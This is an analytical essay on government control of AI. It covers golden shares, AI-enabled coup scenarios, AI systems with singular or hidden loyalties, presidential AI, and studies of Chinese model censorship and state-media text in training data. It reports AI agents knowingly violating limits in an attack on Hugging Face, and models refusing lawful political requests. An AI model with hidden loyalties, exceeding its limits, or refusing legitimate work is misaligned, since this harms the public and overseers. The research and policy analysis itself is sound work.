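A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions, however little the share is worth. The government received a single preferred share in U.S. Steel as part of the agreement that let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion (S&P Global, 2025). When the deal closed, the company's charter required consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cut planned investment, close plants before set dates or buy competing American businesses. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power* reported that this consent had to come from Donald Trump personally, or someone he designated, while he was president, and that the power would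 then pass to government departments. In November 2025, Trump also used the share to put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025).

The first test came three months after the deal, when U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, though it promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers. It then reversed the decision. The White House said it had blocked the move "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Associated Press, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing Steel*, 2025).

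The company's chief executive, David Burritt, gave a different account in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said that Trump had not vetoed anything and that the company had restarted a furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. He conceded that he would need approval to close a plant. The White House had reason to claim credit, as Burritt did to play down outside control, but both accounts can be true because the threat of a veto can influence a company's decisions without a formal veto.

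A year after the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had not needed to use its golden share but had influenced company decisions "a little bit". He described the method as "noses in, fingers out", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He said Burritt can settle a problem in a 30-second conversation with the president. An instruction given that way leaves courts and journalists very little to examine.

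The agreement may benefit both US Steel and the steelworkers' union. The company's CEO, Burritt, told Semafor in *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) that the agreement had not changed his strategy and that its investment commitments gave him more certainty. The union may gain because the golden share protects jobs that it would otherwise have to bargain for. But the value of that protection depends on the president. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, calls the share "a wild card" under a president who isn't committed to unions.

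The U.S. Steel case shows that a tiny stake can bring political direction, but it doesn't involve speech. China has used similar stakes to control speech. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that a fund under China's internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023 to tighten control over content on a video service and a web browser. China's media regulator had earlier advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. China could already censor these companies by other means, so the shares probably just made its control easier.

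An official with a veto over an AI company's decisions could also use it to bargain, for example by approving the company's next data centre in return for a change in how its model discusses the president. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that fear of retaliation could sway even board members whom the government didn't appoint, and that customers might start choosing suppliers based on the suppliers' relationships with the White House.

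Politicians can have personal interests in these companies too. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had lifted the price, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Taking the stake also made the government less demanding of Intel in one respect, because it gave up its rights to share profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to reclaim the money.

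### How much choice competition gives

The argument that users can switch to another AI system depends on how independent the alternatives are. Several critical layers of the AI industry were already highly concentrated in 2023 (Sitaraman and Narechania 2023, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). If ten chatbots run on one company's chips, an official who can pressure that company can affect all ten. Models that people download and run themselves are more independent, but the leading ones are Chinese, so American officials can easily present restrictions on them as a security measure.

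Private owners of AI can also silence people. The anti-monopoly group OMI says that X and Meta have used AI to identify political dissidents on their platforms and ban their accounts. Lukianoff himself complains that existing private models share the biases of the expert class. If they do, users gain little from being able to choose among them. But a company, unlike a government that controls AI, can't tax or imprison a customer who leaves.

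### General taxes and rules

Thierer would deal with AI's problems through "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations". Taxing every company at the same rate raises public money without putting an official in the boardroom. A safety rule that applies to every laboratory is also harder than a veto to use against one of them.

The weakness is that companies can capture regulators, as Thierer's own history shows. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn found it so thoroughly captured that he helped abolish it.

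The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which US airlines could compete and what they could charge. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated aircraft safety and continued to do so after the board was abolished. The board's history is therefore a better argument against letting officials ration AI licences than against safety testing. Safety tests can also limit competition, though, since a test that OpenAI can easily afford may be expensive enough to keep a small rival out of the market.

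### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to keep AGI in private companies but spread their ownership as widely as possible. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States. In his example, no country could own more than about 20% of the company. Some shares would carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. The shares with the most votes could be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

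The host government, probably that of the United States, would set the safety rules and could halt development until the company met them. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise credible, the company would keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Politicians and wealthy people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

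Bostrom suggests kill switches for the American data centres. Several foreign governments would each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals to the centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. It would take two-thirds of the group to shut the centres down if the American government broke its promise. An American president would be unlikely to accept this arrangement for a technology central to national defence.

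One argument for private development is that the main protection against abuse is a dual veto, in which the government can stop a company from releasing something dangerous and the company can decline to build what the government wants. A state project would lack the company's veto. It might also lose much of the government's check, because secrecy can keep most officials from knowing about the project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

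The dual veto fails if the company and the government want the same thing. Bostrom expects that very fast progress would outrun ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the company or run it jointly with its managers. The closer they work, the less likely either is to refuse the other. He is neutral on whether there should be one AGI company or many. In the single-company version, the government could help the chosen firm by denying chips to its competitors, which would remove the choice between companies that liberals rely on.

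Bostrom also considers his model fairer than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they controlled a project equally and nobody else had any say, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership slightly lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

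For an American voter, the comparison is reversed. Equal votes among citizens would give a coefficient of 0 within the United States, whereas the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's public shares. Bostrom doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control, which is a fair reply, but the argument then depends on that doubt rather than on the arithmetic.

### Leicht's plan for spreading power

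The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the state will take charge of frontier AI whatever liberals say, because the security risks are real and frightened officials will act on them. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), he therefore looks for security measures that don't put all the power in one place.

He is most worried about secrecy. Under Trump's June executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps decide which models the government reviews. Officials who see a model weeks before its release can delay it without banning it, by taking longer over their tests. Once the review criteria are classified, only people with security clearances can judge them, and intelligence agencies can use that as a reason to take on more of the work.

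Leicht would spread the power in several ways:

- Civilian agencies would keep a role in testing models, so that intelligence agencies don't do it all.
- Congress would quickly pass a modest law, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, to limit what the president can do alone.
- Independent evaluators would become so good at testing models that the NSA could no longer claim to be the only competent judge.
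- A body with subpoena power but no power to regulate would run the kind of incident investigations that METR wants.
- Whistleblowers would get legal protection, including those who work where AI companies and the military overlap.

These measures would make abuse harder to hide, but Leicht admits that none of them would stop a truly hostile government. Outside evaluators need access, which officials could withdraw. Congress can also make things worse if it waits for a crisis before acting, as he thinks it did with the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

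Congress has since become more likely to act as a check. Democrats won control of it in November, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that he expects them to investigate the government's corporate stakes in 2027. But this check depends on who controls Congress, which the next election could change.

### Executives whom nobody elected

The most serious objection is that private AGI might also produce a dictator. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively argues that if the first AGI project could grow into something like a world government, a state should lead it. Nobody designed company boards to restrain political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. A chief executive whose AGI obeyed him could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

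Defenders of private development can answer that a company in that position would still face courts, police and an army that it doesn't control, whereas a president would already command the army. This answer is weaker if AGI lets the company overpower the state, or if the army depends on systems the company builds. Forethought's argument also applies mainly to a project far ahead of its rivals. If several companies were close together, a power-hungry executive would face competitors with similar technology and strong reasons to expose him. But people who oppose racing on safety grounds object to this close competition.

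### Objections to a small public option

Many objections to government AI assume that the government's model would be dominant or that officials would have power over private companies. Neither would be true of Klein's public option, because private models would stay on the market and officials would have no veto over them. Sacks's fear that AI will "curate reality" makes little sense for a model that people can leave for ChatGPT, and the monopoly on knowledge that Lukianoff fears would not exist.

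Nighohossian's objections also apply to a small project, but the stakes are lower. Taiwan has spent a little over $7 million on its own language model, according to Sanders and colleagues, so a failure would cost less than many road projects. Choosing which sources to trust is a problem for a project of any size, though the Swiss approach, in which academics are in charge and the model's weights are public, would make political meddling harder to hide.

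A small public option can also become a monopoly for some of its users. If a government required its own model in state schools and benefits offices, people could still buy private models, but a pensioner whose claim depended on the official chatbot could not choose a private one to handle it.

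## The argument that AI frees rulers from needing human cooperation

Some researchers think AI would be more dangerous in a government's hands than railways or television stations, because it could do the work of the people a government relies on, including its officials and soldiers. A state railway still needs train drivers, and a state television station needs editors and technicians, who can walk out or leak an embarrassing memo to a newspaper.

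In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy, and a workforce to pay for both. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and a ruler who loses too much of their support falls from power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could avoid this dependence with an army and police force of drones and robots that followed every order.

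*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons why federal employees in the United States refuse orders. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, and a later president's prosecutors might charge them if they obey an illegal order. They also have their own morals and politics. An AI system has no career to protect and can't be sent to prison. The paper predicts that agencies will use AI systems built to obey and to keep secrets unless the law requires otherwise. It notes that the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up.

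### Two orders from Richard Nixon's White House

In September 1972, two months before a presidential election, White House counsel John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of hundreds of people who worked for or had donated to President Nixon's opponent, George McGovern. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators, who found no sign that the IRS had acted on it.

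A year later, officials' refusals failed to stop an order from President Nixon. He told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate break-in and wanted the president's tapes. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening.

Nixon needed only one person to sign Cox's dismissal, and he could keep asking officials until one agreed. Hundreds of tax investigations would have needed the cooperation of a whole agency, and the agency's head and his boss had both refused. The resignations still hurt Nixon. The public had seen two senior officials lose their jobs over the order, and within two weeks he had to accept a new special prosecutor.

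IRS software already starts audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, without a human decision in each case, according to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). That software follows fixed rules and has no political purpose. If the White House gave a more capable system a list of people to audit, the system wouldn't refuse as Walters did unless somebody had designed it to.

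### Loyalty to one person

Davidson and colleagues call AI systems "singularly loyal" when they obey one person or a small group above everyone else. Loyalty here means only that the developer has ranked one person's instructions, such as a president's, first.

The three researchers don't expect AI to be "slavishly loyal" by default. They think officials, journalists and engineers will press for systems that obey the law, especially in the army. But they also think leaders will press for systems that obey the leaders themselves, who already have authority over the people who buy the systems. In one of their scenarios, a military short of time buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority.

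Even a careful designer would struggle to write that rule. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also have only the information its operators give it, so an officer could describe a peaceful protest to it as an armed attack. Soldiers can be deceived too, but they can learn what is happening from their phones or from relatives in the crowd.

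A second danger described in the paper is exclusive access to the most capable AI. The researchers estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system that matched the human brain in efficiency, though the wide range shows how uncertain this estimate is. They calculate that a copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept could do 30 working days of thinking in a day. If only one politician could use such a workforce, opponents could not match its lawyers, strategists and hackers.

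A centralised project would make exclusive access easier because, without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models. A private company could also keep its models secret. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps without ever releasing them, and that a company could gain great power this way before outsiders noticed. They think many of these concerns would remain if the state took partial control of the company.

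Davidson and colleagues also warn that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while secretly advancing the interests of whoever instilled those loyalties.

### From an automated civil service to an executive coup

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, usually because soldiers or other elites used or threatened force. An executive coup instead begins with democratic backsliding, which continues until nothing can stop the leader from seizing full power.

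Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen in several scenarios. In one, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, which helps the president because AI systems replace them. The courts let the programme continue. In another scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and keeps personal control of its best systems.

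The table joins these scenarios into one path and compares each step with the AI of late 2026.

| Step | AI that the step needs |
|---|---|
| The president orders agencies to use AI that puts presidential directives first | Today's AI is enough to begin, and the order itself is a political act |
| AI searches officials' emails and memos for disagreement | Today's |
| AI replaces officials who leave | Today's for much routine paperwork, but more dependable AI for jobs that need judgement across many cases |
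| Agencies use the extra capacity to pursue opponents | Today's, where the records are already digital |
| The government takes over frontier development and restricts access to the best model | None, because this step needs legal power and political support |
| The president's party wins landslides through superhuman strategy and persuasion | Beyond today's |
| A cyberattack, falsely blamed on a foreign power, justifies emergency rule | Today's, and some states could do it with human hackers |
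| The president dissolves the legislature and nobody can resist | Beyond today's, unless soldiers and police cooperate |

In April 2025, the researchers wrote that the three dangers they described (singular loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access) all depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. That now looks too cautious for the cyberattack, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but it still holds for the steps that would make a coup succeed.

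Persuasion may be the weakest part of the argument. In the scenario, AI-written campaigns make the president so popular that he can close the legislature without serious opposition. But the researchers admit that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at political strategy. Voters also judge a government by prices, wars and hospitals, which a clever message can't always explain away. If persuasion weren't enough, the president would need force, which means either human soldiers willing to obey or robots that could replace them. If he had neither, the soldiers' refusal to obey would remain the country's most important human check.

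The early steps could do lasting damage even if no coup followed. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about AI loyal to a leader being used inside bodies that exist to restrain that leader, such as electoral commissions. Replacing a few dozen people there might matter more than automating a whole transport department.

### A president with an opinion on everything

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks much of this is possible with existing tools. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) takes its name from the legal theory that all executive power in the United States belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this theory. But in practice, one person cannot supervise about 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees. Harry Truman predicted that his successor,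 the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders in the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

Rozenshtein thinks even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. AI could predict the president's views on the rest. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would run their drafts through it, whether they were writing a rule on wetlands or a label for organic food. The president would occasionally check a sample of its answers, and engineers would correct the model.

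The Trump administration has tried a crude form of AI supervision. In early 2025 its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked federal employees to describe their week's work and used AI to assess whether their jobs were essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same method could detect dissent in emails and chat messages. He doesn't show that DOGE looked for dissent, but doing so would need no technical breakthrough.

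He and Davidson's team mostly have different dangers in mind, which is why they seem to disagree about how soon the danger arrives. A president can use AI to watch officials long before AI can replace them. An official who knows that software reads every message may stop questioning orders, even though he could still refuse them.

In a reply titled *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that presidents would gain more from information flowing up to them than from opinions flowing down. He imagines a private model in the Oval Office, connected to separate AI agents for diplomacy, defence, law and other areas. With this system, the president would depend less on advisers to learn what the government knew.

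AI could also replace the officials who report to a president. These officials can restrain the president by choosing what to report, and the honest ones do it by bringing bad news. DiNapoli fears that a model that flattered its user would create an echo chamber at the top of government. He also finds that few legal limits would apply, because most current restrictions on government AI come from orders that a president can ignore. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and the duty to keep records would still bind the president. The president also may not delegate some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill.

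The democratic argument for a more obedient bureaucracy is that voters elect the president, not the department heads who quietly delay the president's programme. Rozenshtein sketches this argument but rejects it. He thinks delay, professional independence and expert dissent may be what prevents tyranny. But delay also protects bad agencies and defeats good policies, so he can't defend all of it. AI could make it harder for officials to stall lawful policies while still letting them refuse to commit crimes, but a president who wanted to prevent both could use the same system.

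### A state too strong or too weak

Keeping AI out of government also has dangers. Bullock and colleagues base their argument on *The Narrow Corridor*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that liberty survives only in a narrow space between a state that society can't restrain and a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score countries on the power of the state and of society. In its results, the state dominates in China after 1949 and Iran after 1979, the Democratic Republic of the Congo scores low on both measures, and Britain and the United States stay inside the corridor. These placements largely match the book's, but the match is weak confirmation if the model learned from the book or from discussions of it.

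Bullock's team says the space is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, a balance that works in one country may fail in another, and new technology can upset it. They cite research suggesting that factory jobs helped democracy, because industrial workers could organise mass protests that were hard to suppress. If AI did most of the work, a strike would do a ruler much less harm.

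Taxes matter for a similar reason. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues fear the same effect if governments came to rely on taxing AI companies. But the revenue alone doesn't determine whether a country stays democratic. Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, though it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

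AI could also weaken the state. If criminals, companies and political groups adopted it faster than public agencies did, the government might lose its ability to enforce laws or protect an election. Banning AI from every government office would preserve the need for human officials, but they might be unable to do their jobs.

The corridor metaphor suggests looking at what each government AI system does, though it doesn't measure how much government AI is too much. Software that chooses whom to audit or arrest replaces people who might have refused, while software that pays pensions faster strengthens the state without removing anyone whose refusal was likely to matter. Bullock and colleagues warn that if agencies adopt controllable AGI without deliberately spreading control over it, very few people will end up making the decisions.

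### How complete the automation has to be

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't prove that people have lost their freedom for good, and calls for an explanation of why the usual means of correction would fail. One possible explanation is that AI frees rulers from needing human cooperation, but this depends on how many people they still rely on.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the order goes through quietly about 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). If AI that always complies takes over 15 of the jobs, the figure rises to 59%. The numbers are invented, and real people influence one another, so one refusal may lead to others. But partial automation can greatly weaken this check, even if a ruler still needs a few people.

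So far, governments have adopted AI slowly. A federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. That is more than three times the number in the 2023 inventory, but the inventory counts a translation tool the same as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that AI had yet to transform the executive branch. Bullock's team cites a tax department whose model correctly identified fake companies. Even after inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

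An American president also needs people outside the executive branch. Judges, grand jurors, members of Congress and the state officials who run elections don't work for the White House, so automating federal agencies wouldn't replace them. The magazine Persuasion describes an example from 2026 that didn't involve AI. The Justice Department had forced out career prosecutors, which weakened internal resistance, but grand juries across the country then rejected its indictments and its cases became easier for courts to overturn. O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that AI could act too fast for a court to stop it. A judge can free a prisoner afterwards, but some harms, such as a leak of somebody's medical records, can't be undone.

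Buying from several suppliers would help too, since a leader would have to make more than one company's systems obey. But a supplier's objections hardly matter where a downloadable model is good enough. DOGE used a Meta model whose weights were public, and Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not prevent this.

The most hopeful reply is that developers could build AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a human official because it would have no job or pension to lose. Every copy would refuse, so a president couldn't keep asking until one complied, as Nixon did until he reached Robert Bork. But anyone able to retrain the system could change every copy too, and changing a finished model's behaviour is inexpensive. An AI may also recognise a limit and still violate it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging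 Face.

The ability to refuse orders matters most when weapons are involved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow the kind of human disobedience that has mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. Generals have a good reason to want less disobedience, because a robot that disobeyed too readily would be useless in battle.

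### Signs that the check is weakening

A count of AI tools would reveal little about whether officials can still refuse. Better evidence would come from decisions that can hurt people, such as audits, arrests, benefit cuts and the use of force:

- Officials approve almost every AI recommendation within seconds, or no named person approves it at all.
- Contracts or standing instructions rank a leader's wishes above the law, or the government keeps those instructions secret even from Congress.
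- AI replaces lawyers, inspectors or election staff whose job includes saying no to the leader.
- Only a few political appointees can use the most capable model, and nobody independent can read the records of what they asked it.
- One commander can direct large numbers of armed machines without another person's agreement.
- An agency loses so many staff that it could no longer work if it switched the AI off.

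Refusals and leaks are harder to interpret. A year without resignations could mean that nobody gave an improper order, that officials were too frightened to object, or that AI carried out an improper order without any official knowing. Investigators could tell these apart by sending test orders through the system, including some that are plainly illegal, and recording who or what stopped them. If people stopped most of the test orders one year and almost none the next, and the AI had not become better at refusing them, the human check on leaders would have weakened, even if no leader had yet exploited this.

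## State influence over what AI models say

An AI system that obeys a ruler could do some of the work of officials and propagandists. A chatbot could spread propaganda by changing what millions of people read when they ask about an election or a protest. Many of the abuses that critics of government control fear haven't happened yet, but this one has, and researchers can study it by asking models from different countries the same questions and comparing their answers.

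Most of the evidence comes from China. Much of it concerns private companies' models, so it also shows how much influence a state can have without owning the developer.

### Where a government can intervene

A government can influence what a model says through the text it learns from. China's national standard for AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), tells developers to check a sample from every data source, reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter what they keep. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

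Developers in democracies filter political material too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from a European model's data, and cites a Latvian regulator's restrictions on Russian state media in support. The developers' reasons are good, but a different government could restrict different websites.

Developers can also change a model's politics after the main training. DeepSeek built its R1 model on an earlier one, V3. V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time in December 2024, and R1 did so only 30% of the time a month later, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. The two models share a base, so the drop probably came from what DeepSeek did to R1 afterwards.

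A model's standing instructions can also change its answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Instructions that don't mention politics can also affect political answers. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that telling a model it was working for a company in the United States generally made its answers less favourable to the Chinese government.

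The last place to intervene is between the model and the user, where a separate program can block a question or an answer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) sent 200 prompts critical of China to Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and Moonshot's filter rejected 55 of them.

Users who run their own copy of a model avoid the company's filter, but any censorship from training stays in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1 avoided political questions in several languages and passed this behaviour on to models trained on its answers. Derived models don't always inherit the behaviour, though. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A model derived from it answered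 that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

### China's approval test

China makes AI companies censor their models and punishes them if they fail, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The government's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. The internet regulator then audits how the models respond to political questions.

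*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, describes China's registration process for AI services. Each company submits 2,000 test questions, and its model must either refuse to answer or keep to the approved line on at least 90% of them. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had completed registration.

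The regulator tries to discourage needless refusals by allowing a model to refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the test. But CEIAS thinks the companies probably write those questions themselves, so they can choose ones unrelated to any sensitive subject. A company then risks much more from one answer that offends the regulator than from many unnecessary refusals.

### How much Chinese models censor

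Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in Chinese and (for all but one model) in English. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media.

When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

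Weaker technology alone wouldn't explain these differences, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Chinese training data is another possible innocent cause, but switching from Chinese to English changed the refusal rates less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Its timing is only a hint that the rules caused the change, because it also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved this.

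Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a sharper test. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They then counted how often each group of models refused, in English:

| Developer's country | Request set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
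|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (four models) | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the place names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

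The Chinese models refused to help with organising more often than with criticism. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, but only 42% of requests to criticise one without organising anybody. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a lot of complaint but removed posts that could lead to collective action. An opposition party is at a serious disadvantage if a chatbot will discuss the government's failings but won't help to plan a rally.

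These results have limits. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, Liu's team couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the overall difference in political refusals between Chinese and American models. Counting refusals also leaves out evasive answers, which made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English.

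By late 2026, evasion and propaganda seemed to have become more important than refusal. Ozerov, of the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of questions to newer models in five languages and found that most of the Chinese ones rarely refuse and often endorse the official position instead. But one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

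Chinese government messaging can also appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the messaging displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin responses. When asked how Australia views the international order, one model went on to praise China's leadership under the Communist Party. CEIAS used an AI model to score the answers and asked each question only once per language, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between languages.

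The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that the answers of the model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used an earlier CAISI report on DeepSeek to declare that "American AI dominates". The results agree with independent work, but the US government has an interest in finding propaganda in Chinese models.

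People outside China use these models too. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Uber and Airbnb had built services on it. Most of those customers will never notice the censorship, because a food delivery app has little reason to discuss Tiananmen Square, but the same model might mislead a student who uses it for a history essay.

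### State media in foreign models

American AI models learn Chinese from online text that the Chinese government helps write, even though the companies that make them don't need approval from China's internet regulator. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, pointed out that China bans Wikipedia and that Baidu Baike, the government-backed alternative, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia.

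Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) later traced the effect step by step in *State media control influences large language models*. They first collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for overlapping text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training AI. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

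Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models correctly completed 3% to 10% of the phrases. The models had probably seen those phrases in training.

The team then showed that such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an American model with published weights, and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other news articles on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

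If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

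A final test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in that language, compared with English. This result is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies can check how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. The researchers think the influence has been unintentional so far, but worry that governments will now seek it deliberately.

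Private ownership of AI does not protect against this kind of influence, because the government controls the newspapers rather than the model. The influence should be most effective where one government dominates everything written in a language. An American president would find it very hard to dominate what is written in English.

### The American order against "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence AI models as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", as Lawfare quotes the order.

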